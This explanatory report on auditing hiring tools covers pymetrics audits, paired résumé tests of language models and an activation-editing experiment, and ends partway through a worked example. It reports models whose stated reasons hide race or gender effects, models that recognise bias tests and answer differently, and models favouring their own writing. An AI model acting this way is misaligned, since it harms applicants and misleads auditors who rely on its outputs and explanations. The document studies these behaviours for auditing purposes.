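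### What the inspectors could see

A published impact ratio might not have revealed the filter. If a recruiter excludes women from a search, the tool never scores them, so an auditor who compares scores has no women to count. New York's law also does not cover searches for people who have not yet applied. An inspector can find the filter by looking at the search screen or the product's documentation.

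Guessing applicants' characteristics can distort the impact ratio. Suppose that 100 men and 100 women apply, and a tool advances 40 men and 30 women. The impact ratio for women is 0.75, which is below four-fifths. Now suppose the vendor guesses sex from names and gets one in five of each sex wrong, whether or not they advanced. The group labeled as women contains 80 women and 20 men, of whom about 32 advance (80 × 0.3 + 20 × 0.4). About 38 of those labeled as men advance. An auditor using these labels would calculate a ratio of 32 ÷ 38, or 0.84, and report that the tool passed the four-fifths rule. Nobody could detect the error from the published figures, but an inspector could find it by asking where the labels came from.

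The inspectors made these findings without any model's weights. However, they did not publish selection rates that would show how many people each problem affected, and their report contains no evidence of tests that could rule out bias inside the models.

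## One vendor examined through its code and through its results

In the United States, researchers have studied one vendor, pymetrics, through both its code and its results. In 2020, computer scientists at Northeastern University examined the code it uses to build hiring models, and the company passed their audit. In 2026, another team analysed four years of its recommendations and found adverse impact against Black applicants in about one position in ten. (Harver, another hiring-software company, bought pymetrics in August 2022.)

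### How pymetrics builds and tests a model

Applicants play a set of short computer games, adapted from psychology experiments, that record traits such as appetite for risk. *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms* (Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues, 2021) explains how pymetrics turns the game data into a recommendation. The employer first gets 50 to 100 of its best performers in the job to play the same games. A pymetrics data scientist then trains a model to tell those employees apart from a sample of past players. The model scores applicants by how closely they resemble the employees. By default, pymetrics recommends applicants who score above the 50th percentile and highly recommends those above the 70th.

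Before releasing a model, the data scientist tests it on a reference sample, typically more than 10,000 past players who volunteered their race and sex. The sample contains equal shares of each group. If any group's impact ratio is below 0.8 at either cut-off, the data scientist must find another model or abandon the project. Frida Polli, then the company's chief executive, told Fortune (2019) that the four-fifths rule is a "minimum standard for avoiding bias" and that most common hiring practices fail it.

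### What the auditors examined

The auditors received internal manuals and eight notebooks from pymetrics. Notebooks are files in which data scientists combine code with notes and results. One was a blank template, and seven came from finished client projects. The company had picked five of the seven at random from the previous six months. It included the sixth because the client had asked for extensive changes to the fairness test, and the seventh came with all its data. The auditors worked on a remote machine provided by pymetrics so that the code would stay under the company's control. For the project with data, they could run the finished model on inputs of their choice and train new versions of it, which in effect gave them internal access to one small model with 64 inputs.

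They asked five questions. The first was whether the code calculated the four-fifths test as the manuals described, and it did. The second was whether models used race or sex as inputs, and they did not. The training data also contained no obvious proxies, such as postcodes.

The third question was whether a dishonest client could get a biased model past the test. The auditors invented employee data, for instance by overrepresenting white men among the best performers. Every attack failed because the software either found no model that passed or found one that did.

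The fourth question concerned pymetrics' own staff. Nothing in the software stopped a data scientist from uploading an untested model. The company relied instead on a checklist of more than 100 questions and a review by a second data scientist, and the auditors considered these reasonable protection.

Finally, the auditors checked whether how the company prepared the data could distort the test. When a player's results were incomplete, the software filled the gaps with the median for all players. Black players tended to have more gaps, and because groups often played differently, the median might misrepresent them. The auditors tried six other ways of filling the gaps in the reference sample, and the model still passed at every cut-off up to the 80th percentile.

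The auditors wrote that they were "comfortable stating that pymetrics passed the audit", subject to its limits. Their two published accounts differ on one point. The paper reports that retraining with other gap-filling methods produced no model that beat the original on fairness or accuracy. The earlier report, *Auditing the pymetrics Model Generation Process* (Wilson, Mislove and colleagues), describes one retrained model as the "fairest" overall, although it identified 68% of the successful employees instead of 75%. The statements are compatible if the paper meant that no model was better on both counts. But the trade-off could matter in a disparate-impact case, where a plaintiff may look for a less discriminatory alternative.

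### Objections to the audit

The auditors had agreed in advance not to question the four-fifths rule or the choice of groups, and not to test combinations of race and sex. They explained that pymetrics was interested in combinations, but that choosing a less accurate model to meet a standard the regulations did not require could invite a legal dispute. They also did not check whether the games predict job performance. Wilson told HR Brew, "I'm not a cognitive scientist," in *What does an "audit" for bias in automated hiring tech really mean?* (2022).

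Other critics focused on independence. Pymetrics paid Northeastern University $104,465 under a *University-Industry Sponsored Research Agreement*, which also let the company use the university's name in a press release. Four of the paper's eight authors worked for pymetrics. Ryan Carrier, whose organisation ForHumanity certifies AI auditors, told HR Brew that reports like this one are "a consulting gig" and not audits. *Confronting Power and Corporate Capture at the FAccT Conference* (Young, Katell and Krafft, 2022) lists pymetrics among its keywords. It calls on FAccT, which published the pymetrics paper, to do more about conflicts of interest than have authors disclose their funding.

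In their paper, Wilson and colleagues responded to the concern about money. The payment was a grant to the university, which received all of it before pymetrics saw the findings. They argued that if only unpaid audits counted as objective, few people could afford to do them, and graduate students would work for nothing. The contract barred pymetrics from editing the results but let it have trade secrets removed, and the report's section on model training is blacked out at the company's request. The auditors did not tell pymetrics which tests they planned. Pymetrics employees contributed to the paper's background, design and discussion, but the auditors say those employees did not write or alter the audit's methods or results.

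Wilson also signed a non-compete agreement, which he describes in *Algorithm Audits*. It barred him from working for pymetrics' competitors, so it protected the company's secrets more than the audit's independence.

Brookings' *Auditing employment algorithms for discrimination* considered the pymetrics audit much more thorough than one HireVue had commissioned, which relied on documents and interviews. But the Northeastern team had assumed that pymetrics was acting in good faith, and Brookings argued that auditors should not generally do so. The team did watch a pymetrics employee build and release a model, to confirm that the code matched what the company used. Brookings also noted that the audit had not disclosed specific bias statistics for finished models, though the auditors published a chart for one.

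"Passed" could easily be taken to mean more than the audit had shown. *Outsider Oversight* warns that hiring-tool companies can use even a well-run audit to disguise deeper failures. In Axios' *Taming the wild west of AI-based hiring*, Polli described the audit as a check that the tests had no disparate impact by race or sex. The auditors had tested the company's procedure and run one model on a reference sample, but they had not looked at how any employer's applicants fared.

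### Four million applications

For *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) obtained records of 4,197,168 applications by about 3.4 million people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers, from December 2018 to December 2022. The records included each applicant's game results, score and recommendation, and the race of about 40% of applicants. Their agreement with pymetrics let the company review the paper for 30 days and remove confidential information, but not change or block the findings.

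The researchers first pooled all the data, as pymetrics' own staff had done in an earlier study. The company had recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of White applicants, an impact ratio of 0.90. No racial group's ratio was below 0.8.

They then tested each position separately and counted it as showing adverse impact only if the ratio was below 0.8 and the gap was statistically significant. Testing hundreds of positions will produce some significant gaps by chance, so they used a stricter significance threshold.

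| Group | Pooled recommendation rate | Positions with adverse impact against the group | Share of the group's applications that went to those positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 52.5% | 82 of 772 (10.62%) | 25.87% |
| Asian | 53.3% | 47 of 883 (5.32%) | 14.74% |
| Hispanic | 56.8% | 6 of 748 (0.80%) | 1.56% |
| White | 58.3% | 4 of 877 (0.46%) | 0.82% |

Without the stricter threshold, the number of positions with adverse impact against Black applicants rises from 82 to 136. Gaps at positions with many applicants are more likely to be statistically significant, which partly explains why a tenth of the positions received a quarter of the applications. If pymetrics had recommended Black applicants to those positions at the same rate as the most-favoured group, 11,513 more of their applications would have advanced.

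The combinations that the 2020 audit left out look worse. Positions with adverse impact against Black women received 43.84% of Black women's applications.

The researchers' press summary, Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection*, states two of these findings differently from the paper. It gives 26% as the share of Black applicants affected, but in the paper that is the share of applications. A higher share of Black applicants, 30.70%, applied to at least one such position. The summary also says that the tools "increase racial bias", which the study could not show because it had no data on how these employers chose people before using pymetrics.

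The figures have other limits. Most applicants did not give their race, and those who did may not be typical. Bommasani and colleagues treat "do not recommend" as a rejection, which is plausible given that positions drew an average of 2,404 applications, but they do not know what employers did next. Many applicants lived outside the United States, where the four-fifths rule has no legal force.

### How pooling hides a disparity

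Suppose an auditor pools the results for two positions, each with 200 Black and 200 White applicants.

| Position | Black applicants recommended | White applicants recommended | Lower rate ÷ higher rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse | 140 of 200 (70%) | 100 of 200 (50%) | 0.71 |
| Finance | 80 of 200 (40%) | 120 of 200 (60%) | 0.67 |
| Both, pooled | 220 of 400 (55%) | 220 of 400 (55%) | 1.00 |

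A Black applicant for the finance job gains nothing from the warehouse's preferences.

Opposite disparities are probably not the main explanation at pymetrics, where only four positions showed adverse impact against White applicants. Pooling can also hide a large gap by averaging it with small ones. Suppose the finance job is one of four positions of equal size, and the other three each recommend 58% of Black and 60% of White applicants. The pooled rates are 53.5% and 60%, a ratio of 0.89, which is close to the real figure.

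The pooled figures satisfied New York's law, which lets auditors combine positions and employers. BABL AI's *Summary of Bias Audit Results* (2023) covers every pymetrics model that employers with a presence in the city used in 2022, the last year of the 2026 study's data. It gives impact ratios of 0.915 for Black applicants and 0.917 for Asian applicants, and an overall verdict of "PASS". The vendor did the calculations, and BABL AI reviewed the vendor's documents, procedures and samples of the data.

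Those calculations seem to contain a mistake. The summary counts 161,030 White applicants, of whom 152,744 also gave their sex. At the published rates, almost none of the other 8,286 passed. The same is true of the Black, Asian and Hispanic applicants who didn't give their sex, so pymetrics may have included these people in the totals but left out those who passed. Excluding applicants who didn't give their sex, the ratio is about 0.94 for Black applicants and about 0.89 for Asian applicants. Both ratios still pass, but readers could have found the problem using only the published table.

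### Rejecting the same people repeatedly

Pymetrics keeps a person's game results for 330 days and reuses them for other clients, so several employers may judge an applicant on the same results. Of the people who applied to exactly four positions, about 10% were not recommended for any of them. If each application had independently had the average 42% chance of rejection, the figure would be about 3%. Only 522 people applied to exactly ten positions, and 4% of them, about 21 people, were not recommended for any.

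In some cases, two employers used the same model, so failing at one guaranteed failing at the other. This affected few people. More often, the models were different but gave similar weight to the same game results.

Bommasani and colleagues compared these results with an earlier experiment in which economists sent about 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large US companies. In that experiment, repeated rejections were about as common as they would be if employers decided independently. The comparison is limited because the economists designed their résumés to be about equally appealing. Real applicants differ in ability, and a weak one may do badly everywhere even if every employer judges independently. Bommasani and colleagues acknowledge that they had no measure of applicants' quality.

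They also had pymetrics run 939 randomly chosen applicants through 495 of its models. Every applicant got a recommendation from at least 52 of them. Because people do not apply everywhere, the researchers then limited the simulation to models that had assessed people with overlapping applications. An applicant then needed 25 applications to reduce the risk of being rejected every time below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent.

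An audit of one employer cannot detect this pattern, however much access the auditor has to that employer's model. Detecting it requires records that link the same person's applications across employers, and the vendor holds those records.

### Why both findings can be true

The 2020 audit took place in the middle of the period that the 2026 study covers, so later changes at the company don't fully explain the difference. The number of models audited matters more, because if 10.6% of positions had adverse impact, five models picked at random would include none of them about 57% of the time (0.894^5 ≈ 0.57). The auditors also did not claim to cover models that pymetrics had customised for particular clients, whereas the later study included every position.

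The two teams also tested different people. A model must treat groups similarly in the reference sample before pymetrics releases it, but applicants for a finance job in London may differ from that sample in ways that affect their scores. If the White applicants happen to play more like the job's current staff than White players in general do, a gap can appear without any change to the model. Wilson and colleagues could not establish whether the reference sample resembled real applicants, and warned that if it did not, the bias tests might be flawed.

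The auditors were reassured because pymetrics said that it retested models on real applicants every year and replaced any that failed. But the audit did not cover this annual check, which was the one most likely to catch the disparities that the later study found. The check may have caught some of them, since the 2026 results would include a faulty model's recommendations even if pymetrics later replaced the model.

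The company's rules may also have left some disparities undetected. Its manual, quoted in the auditors' report, told staff to test each position and location separately, as the 2026 study did. But it also told them to ignore any group that made up less than 2% of the data. If 5,000 people who gave their race applied for a job and 90 of them were Black, pymetrics would have left Black applicants out of the test, while the researchers would have included them.

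### What neither study examined

Code access showed that the models did not take race or sex as inputs and that a client could not easily get around the fairness test. Recommendations alone could not have shown either. But reading the code could not have revealed who would apply for each job or how the model would score those applicants.

Nobody has explained the gaps in the 82 positions. An auditor with both the models and the applicants' game results could remove one game's measurements at a time, retrain the model, and see whether the gap narrowed and how much accuracy the model lost. These tests would help show whether an employer could have used a less discriminatory model. Bommasani and colleagues could not determine this because they could not see how pymetrics developed its models. These tests would be feasible because pymetrics trained its own small models instead of renting one.

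Neither study tested whether high scorers did better at their jobs, a question an employer would have to address when defending a test with a disparate impact. Neither covered age or disability, although a timed game could plausibly disadvantage older or disabled people.

The researchers' access ended in December 2025 and the agreement required them to delete the data, so further research depends on the vendor. They worry that their findings will discourage other companies from sharing data voluntarily, and they want legislators to consider requiring vendors to give researchers access.

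## Paired résumé tests of language models

The 2026 study of pymetrics could not establish what caused the gaps it found. For tools that read résumés, a paired test can partly answer that question. The auditor changes one attribute and compares the decisions. Economists have long run such tests on human employers, and researchers have now run them on language models with hundreds of thousands of applications.

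### Why changing one thing reveals a cause

For *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?* (2004), Bertrand and Mullainathan answered more than 1,300 job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with nearly 5,000 invented résumés. They randomly gave each résumé a distinctively White name, such as Emily Walsh, or a distinctively African American name, such as Lakisha Washington. Résumés with White names received about one callback for every 10 sent, compared with about one for every 15 with African American names.

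Ordinary hiring records could not have shown this, because employers know things about applicants that researchers don't. If an employer calls back fewer Black applicants, the reason may be their race or some difference in experience that the records leave out. Assigning names to résumés at random removes that doubt, because differences in quality average out across thousands of résumés. With a language model, researchers can make a stricter comparison by submitting the same résumé under two names. A recruiter would notice the duplicate, but a model that processes each application separately has no access to the first when it evaluates the second.

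In *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024), Gaebler, Goel and colleagues calculated impact ratios and ran a paired test on the same applications. They used 801 applications for teaching jobs in a Texas school district, keeping only those that included both a résumé and a video interview, which they transcribed. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 rated each applicant from 1 to 5. If only a 5 counted as success, Black and Hispanic applicants succeeded more often than White applicants. White applicants succeeded more often if a 4 was enough, and the groups were nearly equal if a 3 was enough. The ratios were imprecise and could not show whether the differences arose because the model responded to race or because the applicants had different qualifications.

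The researchers then made eight versions of each application, one for each sex in four racial groups. They changed the name, pronouns and title, and removed or replaced other clues to race or sex, but kept the qualifications the same. Any consistent difference in the ratings therefore had to come from the details they changed.

An auditor can run a paired résumé test without access to a model's weights or activations, and without relying on its stated reasons. If a tool rejects a bookkeeper and gives a lack of payroll experience as its reason, but advances the same résumé under another name, that reason cannot explain the difference. The test shows that the name affects the tool's decision, but not how.

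### What the large studies found

Gaebler and colleagues first tested eight models, then eleven for the published version, *Auditing large language models for race & gender disparities* (2025). The models slightly favoured women over men and non-White applicants over White ones. According to the study's supplement, these preferences would change hiring rates by a few percentage points, with the largest gaps at the strictest cut-offs. GPT-3.5 showed the same pattern when the researchers reworded the prompt, left out the interviews, or told it to follow the EEOC's guidance on discrimination.

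In *Measuring Gender and Racial Biases in Large Language Models*, An, Huang and colleagues (2024) used random assignment instead of strict pairs. They generated about 361,000 résumés for 20 entry-level jobs, drew the work history, education and skills at random from realistic distributions, and added random names. GPT-3.5 scored each résumé from 0 to 100. Compared with White men, Black women scored 0.38 points higher, White women 0.22 points higher and Black men 0.30 points lower.

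Even small differences like these matter near a cut-off. If an employer advanced everyone who scored at least 80, about 35% of applicants would pass. Black women's chances would be 1.7 percentage points higher than those of similar White men, and Black men's would be 1.4 points lower. A test of race alone would have shown an overall difference of only 0.07 points between Black and White applicants, because the advantage for Black women offsets the penalty for Black men. In the version published in 2025, An and colleagues reported results for five models, with differences in hiring probability of roughly 1 to 3 points. All five favoured women, and most penalised Black men.

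Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo (2026), in *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, combined 120 real résumés with dozens of names or pronouns and asked each model how qualified the candidate was, whether to hire them, and how much to offer. Across all the models, women were about 14% more likely to get the job than otherwise identical men, but most of the models offered women less money. At the widest gap, one model offered women 89 cents for every dollar it offered men in one industry, though that model's gap was less than 3 cents across all industries combined. An auditor who tested only which applicants advanced would have concluded that these models favoured women and missed the lower offers. The paper grew out of a 2024 thesis, and the models it tested, such as LLaMA 2 and GPT-4, are now several generations old.

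Newer models show smaller effects in at least one careful test. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, sent 40,726 requests to five recent models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, varying applicants' names in hiring, lending and medical triage. None of their 36 planned comparisons between racial groups was statistically significant after they corrected for the number of comparisons. In hiring, the models shortlisted 56% of candidates, and the estimated racial gap of 0.2 percentage points was within the margin of error.

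A finding of no difference is informative only if the test could have detected one. Vohra and Ravikiran checked their test's sensitivity by adding artificial disparities to some of their triage results. They measured an added disparity of 0.50 as 0.48, but could not reliably distinguish disparities of 0.05 or 0.10 from zero. Any auditor who reports finding no difference could run the same kind of check.

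### Why the results differ

One explanation is that newer models behave differently from older ones. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) tested 14 models with more than 24,000 pairs each and found that racial bias had reversed direction. Every model from 2024 or later either showed no racial gap or favoured Black applicants, by up to 3 percentage points. Gaebler and colleagues suspect the cause is post-training, the later stage in which developers try to correct unwanted behaviour. In VoxDev's *AI hiring tools exhibit complex gender and racial biases* (2025), An and colleagues likewise suggest that developers may have overcompensated for some biases while introducing others. Neither team could test its explanation from model outputs alone.

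The model's age cannot be the whole explanation, because GPT-3.5 produced different results in different studies. It favoured women in the experiments by Gaebler and colleagues and by An and colleagues, but favoured men by 1.9 percentage points in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* Gaebler and colleagues found that it rated Black applicants higher than White ones, whereas An and colleagues found a penalty for Black men. The studies used different résumés, names, instructions and possibly versions of the model, so these results don't show which difference mattered.

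The form of the question may also affect the results. Manhattan Institute's *Fairness in AI Decisions About People* describes an experiment in which models chose women more often when comparing a man's résumé with a woman's, but came closer to parity when rating each résumé separately. *Name-Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) gave models an artificial task of choosing between names. All the models favoured female names, as in most of the résumé studies, but they also favoured stereotypically White ones.

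Vohra and Ravikiran tested whether the racial gap reverses between rating and ranking, as an earlier study of charitable aid had reported, and found that it did not. Candidates gained about a tenth of a place in a ranking of four when listed first, an effect at least as large as any racial difference measured in the rankings. An auditor who always listed the White applicant first could mistake this order effect for racial bias.

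The researchers nearly reported a false result. When they reworded the instructions for some applications, Black applicants' ratings appeared to drop by 0.32 points relative to White applicants'. But in that subset, the Black names happened to be on weaker applications. When the researchers compared ratings of the same applications, the effect shrank to 0.01 points.

Published studies are a poor substitute for testing the tool an employer uses. Vendors and critics could each choose a study of the same underlying model that supports their position.

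### A preference for AI-written résumés

Most audits look at race and sex, but a model may also respond to how an applicant wrote the résumé. In *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, Xu, Li and Jiang (2025) took 2,245 human-written résumés from before language models were in wide use. They had several models rewrite the summary at the top of each résumé, then asked each model to choose between its own summary and the human one.

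After the researchers adjusted for measures of writing quality, the five larger models still favoured their own summaries over human-written ones by 67 to 82 percentage points. GPT-4o had the largest gap: it would choose its own version about 91% of the time and the human's 9%. The adjustment was rough, since nobody can measure quality exactly. But in a smaller comparison with human judges, the models consistently chose their own summaries even when the judges thought the human one was better. Preferences for one model's writing over another's were weaker and less consistent.

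Xu and colleagues then simulated hiring in 24 occupations. In each round, five candidates each entered two versions of their résumé, one with a summary written by a human and one with a summary written by the model, and the model picked four of the ten for interviews. The versions with the model's summary were 23% to 60% more likely to be picked, depending on the occupation. Accounting had one of the largest gaps, so an applicant for the bookkeeper's job who wrote their own summary might lose an interview to someone no better qualified. The effect could be smaller in a real tool, which may score whole résumés one at a time, because the first experiment showed the models only the summaries.

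New York's audits would not check whether a tool favours AI-written text, and a tool that strongly favours it could still have impact ratios of 1.0. This preference could also harm a protected group indirectly. For instance, older applicants would lose more interviews if they used AI less often. An auditor who thought to test for the preference could do so without internal access, by submitting the same work history with a human-written summary and an AI-written one.

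A vendor can reduce the preference without changing the model's weights. Telling the models to ignore who or what wrote the text cut GPT-4o's gap from 82 to 61 points and LLaMA 3.3's from 79 to 30. Adding two small models and taking a majority vote cut GPT-4o's gap to 30 points, but two coin flips in place of the small models would have cut it to about 41. A vendor would therefore need to check that the extra votes had not simply made the choices more random.

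### How many pairs a test needs

The size of a paired test depends on how often the two decisions differ. Suppose that changing a name changes the decision in 6% of pairs. In 4% of pairs the tool advances only the man, and in 2% only the woman, so the net difference is 2 percentage points. The auditor wants an 80% chance of detecting this difference (80% power) and will accept a 5% chance of a false alarm if there is none (5% significance). The number of pairs required is about

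(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.06 − 0.02²) ÷ 0.02² ≈ 1,170.

The values 1.96 and 0.84 are the normal-distribution values for 5% significance and 80% power. About 70 of the 1,170 pairs would produce different decisions, roughly 47 in the man's favour and 23 in the woman's. In the other 1,100, the name would make no difference.

Pairing greatly reduces the sample an auditor needs. If the auditor compared separate groups of men and women, and the tool advanced about half of all applicants, detecting the same 2-point difference would take nearly 10,000 people in each group. Random variation in a model's output reduces this advantage. Gaebler and colleagues found that a model's ratings of the same applicant varied by about half a point on their five-point scale. If such variation raised the share of pairs with different decisions from 6% to 20%, the auditor would need about 3,900 pairs. An auditor with partial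 access could get more information from each pair by comparing raw scores.

A broad audit multiplies these figures. Testing ten attributes in twenty job contexts takes 200 tests, which require about 235,000 pairs, or 470,000 model calls. The calls would cost $4,700 at one cent each, or $47,000 at ten cents. A large vendor can afford this, but it is a significant expense for a researcher. Gerszberg and colleagues made about 180,000 queries to most of their models, but ran GPT-4 on only one of their two sets of names to save money. Preparing believable applications for each job may cost more in people's time than the calls do. The auditor would also have to repeat much of the work when the vendor changed its prompt or model.

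Running 200 tests at 5% significance would also produce about ten false alarms for a tool with no bias at all. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of tests. Each test then needs about 3,020 pairs, and the whole audit needs about 600,000 pairs, or 1.2 million calls. Vohra and Ravikiran used a less strict method, the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of false alarms among the reported findings.

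An auditor can save calls with an adaptive search, in which early results determine what to test next. For example, the auditor could run 300 pairs for each of the 200 combinations and continue only with those whose gaps would arise by chance less than a fifth of the time. If the tool had no bias, about 40 would remain. Each of these could then be tested on 2,470 new pairs, which is enough to correct for making 40 comparisons. The total would be about 160,000 pairs instead of 600,000. The second round must use new pairs because the combinations were picked for their large gaps, some of which are due to chance.

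The first round saves calls, but with 6% of decisions differing, it would discard a real 2-point effect about 44% of the time, though it would almost never miss a 5-point one. Pooling results across jobs also saves calls, but it can hide gaps that run in opposite directions, as it does with impact ratios. Testing the 45 two-way combinations of ten attributes, such as being both Black and male, would add 900 tests across the twenty jobs.

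### What the auditor has to get right

The arithmetic applies only to attributes on the auditor's list. Testing more names would not have revealed the preference for AI-written summaries. This limit is the main technical argument for going beyond paired tests, but an auditor can easily add attributes to the list by asking applicants and recruiters what they suspect, or by reading the vendor's prompt.

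The test must also reproduce the conditions in which the tool is used. None of the studies above tested a commercial hiring product. The researchers wrote their own prompts, and An and colleagues' main prompt gave only the job title and a brief instruction. A vendor's prompt may be much longer and include the employer's criteria. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, found that adding realistic details about the employer led to biases that had not appeared in simpler tests. An auditor can avoid the problem by submitting applications through the vendor's product, with the employer's settings. Testing the underlying model directly is a poor substitute unless the vendor supplies its prompt.

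To make credible pairs of résumés, Gaebler and colleagues had to account for colleges that suggested an applicant's race, mentions of a husband or wife, and the location of jobs held during college. They also chose first and last names that plausibly belonged together. They then asked the models to identify each invented applicant's race and sex. In most cases, the answers matched the intended ones more than 90% of the time. Without this check, an auditor might report that race had no effect when the model had not associated the name with any race.

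Names can also suggest social class. Bertrand and Mullainathan found little relationship between the callback rate for a name and the education of mothers who had chosen it. Vohra and Ravikiran could not separate class from race in their own data. Age is even harder to isolate, because an auditor who makes an applicant 20 years older must add either 20 years of experience or an unexplained gap to the résumé, and either could legitimately affect the decision.

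A test can have many pairs but few distinct résumés. Vohra and Ravikiran, for example, made 480 hiring applications by combining 12 profiles with 40 names. An auditor can learn a lot about those 12 profiles from such a design, but less about applicants in general. The 1,170 pairs in the calculation should ideally come from 1,170 different résumés.

A clean result for names also doesn't rule out bias based on other clues. When Gaebler and colleagues removed names, pronouns and other obvious signs of race and sex, the impact ratios barely changed, and a separate statistical model could still predict both traits accurately from the remaining text. An applicant's dialect or previous jobs may still reveal race or sex, so an auditor would have to vary those too, or compare the results for real applicants.

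A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test. Vohra and Ravikiran asked their models what each request was for. When the candidates in a list were identical except for one detail, the models described the request as a fairness or bias test 89% of the time and ranked every such list as a tie, even when the only difference was a hobby. When the researchers mixed candidates of different quality so that no request contained an obvious pair, only 2% of the answers mentioned such a test. But when the researchers offered "fairness test" as one of several possible answers, the models chose it for 70% of these disguised lists and for 74% of lists that contained no racial comparison. Disguising the pairs seems to help, but an auditor cannot reliably measure how much by asking the model.

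## A screening experiment that tested outputs, stated reasons and activations

Karvonen and Marks ran paired tests on eight language models. To look for the cause of the gaps they found, they read the reasons the models gave and altered the activations of the four models whose weights they could download. Their experiment therefore allows a direct comparison of what outputs, stated reasons and internal access each contribute.

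### The models, résumés and prompts

Four of the models were commercial: GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The other four were open-weight models, which anyone can download and run: Gemma-2 27B, two sizes of Gemma-3 and Mistral Small 24B.

The researchers used 111 résumés from real people in information technology, after discarding nine very long ones. They gave the model each résumé under names and pronouns that suggested a Black or White man or woman, and asked whether to interview the candidate.

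Every prompt included one of four instructions against bias. One was a short reminder that discrimination is illegal. Another, from an earlier study by Tamkin and colleagues, stressed that demographic characteristics must not influence the decision, and ruled out both favouring and penalising disadvantaged groups. A third told the model to check its assessment for hidden assumptions. The last was a long statement about equal opportunity, which warned that a language model might favour one group "even with good intentions".

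In the simple version, the prompt contained little besides the instruction and the résumé. The realistic version added the employer's name (Meta, General Motors or Palantir), a description of its culture copied from its careers page, and sometimes the job's location. Some prompts also said that the company could interview only 10 of more than 200 applicants, so the model should accept only candidates in roughly the top 10%.

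### Small gaps in simple tests, larger ones in realistic tests

The table gives the interview rate for Black candidates minus the rate for White candidates in the open-weight models, averaged over the four instructions. The realistic prompts here used Meta's details without the top-10% limit.

| Model | Simple prompt | Realistic prompt | Realistic prompt after the activation edit |
|---|---|---|---|
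| Gemma-2 27B | 0.5 points | 2.1 points | −0.5 points |
| Gemma-3 12B | −0.7 points | 10.3 points | 0.2 points |
| Gemma-3 27B | 0.5 points | 3.8 points | 0.5 points |
| Mistral Small 24B | 1.9 points | 11.6 points | −0.6 points |

With the realistic prompt, Mistral recommended interviews for 45.5% of Black candidates and 33.9% of White candidates with the same résumés. The impact ratio was 0.75, below four-fifths.

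Wherever the added details produced a clear gap, it favoured Black candidates over White ones and women over men. Karvonen and Marks suspected that Meta's statements about diversity caused the gaps, but the gaps were about as large when they deleted those statements.

None of the four instructions worked best for every model. The one from Tamkin and colleagues cut Mistral's racial gap to 4 points, compared with 13 to 15 under the others. For Gemini, the same instruction left a gap of 10.8 points, twice the gap under the hidden-assumptions instruction. A vendor that tested an instruction on one model could not assume it would work on another.

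The commercial models had racial gaps of 6 to 9 points when they answered only yes or no about candidates for Meta. Asking for reasons first removed Gemini's gap. Karvonen and Marks report that it removed the other models' gaps too, but their appendix shows that GPT-4o still favoured Black candidates by an average of 3.9 points, and women by the same amount. Adding the top-10% limit brought the racial gaps to 7.4 points for Gemini, 7.8 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 4.6 for GPT-4o.

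When few people advance, a small gap in percentage points can be a large relative difference. Under the top-10% limit and the hidden-assumptions instruction, GPT-4o recommended 12.6% of Black candidates and 6.3% of White candidates, which is a gap of 6.3 points and an impact ratio of 0.5.

### No mention of race or gender in the stated reasons

Karvonen and Marks next checked whether a reader could have spotted the bias in the models' explanations. They searched for keywords and had GPT-4o review the text. Their blog post about the study, *Race and Gender Bias as an Example of Unfaithful Chain of Thought*, reports that none of the more than 1,000 responses they examined cited race or gender.

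The prompt asked for one or two sentences, so most of these explanations were very short and left out most of what might have affected a decision. It is therefore not very surprising that they did not mention race. The evidence from Claude 4 Sonnet is better because the researchers could read the longer reasoning that its developer had trained it to produce before answering. The model favoured Black and female candidates by 10 to 11 points. The researchers identified 63 résumés on which its decision changed with the candidate's apparent race or sex, and none of the reasoning acknowledged either. Some of those decisions may have changed by chance, but given the size of the overall gap, it is unlikely that all of them did.

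In one pair, Claude recommended interviewing Tamika Williams but rejected Todd Baker, who had the same résumé. In both responses, Claude praised the candidate's 20 years of experience and raised the same doubts about a military background and the résumé's formatting. The experience outweighed the doubts for Williams but not for Baker.

Other experiments have found similar omissions. In *Do models say what they learn?*, researchers trained a small model to decide loan applications by nationality or gender. They therefore knew what determined its decisions, but the model rarely gave nationality or gender as a reason. Explanations can also be misleading when nobody has trained the model to be biased. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) asked models separately whether X is bigger than Y and whether Y is bigger than X. The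 models sometimes gave plausible arguments for answers that contradicted each other.

### How the activation edit works

The edit, called affine concept editing, makes a model's activations neutral on one characteristic and leaves the rest of their content largely unchanged. Karvonen and Marks calculated the edit from a separate set of invented scenarios by Tamkin and colleagues, in which each person's race and gender were known.

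For race, they averaged the activations at a given layer for the White examples, *r*₁, and for the Black examples, *r*₂. They subtracted one average from the other and divided each number in the result by *σ*, the standard deviation of the activations in that position. This stops the numbers that vary most from dominating. (They also added a tiny constant to *σ* to avoid dividing by zero.)

*d* = (*r*₁ − *r*₂) ÷ *σ*

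Dividing *d* by its own length gives *u*, a direction of length 1. How far an activation *v* lies along that direction is the dot product *v* · *u*: multiply the matching numbers and add the results. The neutral target, *b*, is halfway between the two groups' averages along that direction:

*b* = ½ (*r*₁ · *u* + *r*₂ · *u*)

The edit then moves every activation to the target:

*v*′ = *v* − (*v* · *u* − *b*) *u*

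This example uses two numbers per activation, though a real activation contains thousands. Suppose the White average is (14, 7), the Black average is (2, 1), and the standard deviations are 4 and 1.5. The difference between the averages is (12, 6), and dividing it by the standard deviations gives (3, 4). This has length 5, so *u* is (0.6, 0.8). The White average lies at 14 × 0.6 + 7 × 0.8 = 14 along this direction, and the Black average lies at 2. The target is 8, halfway between them.

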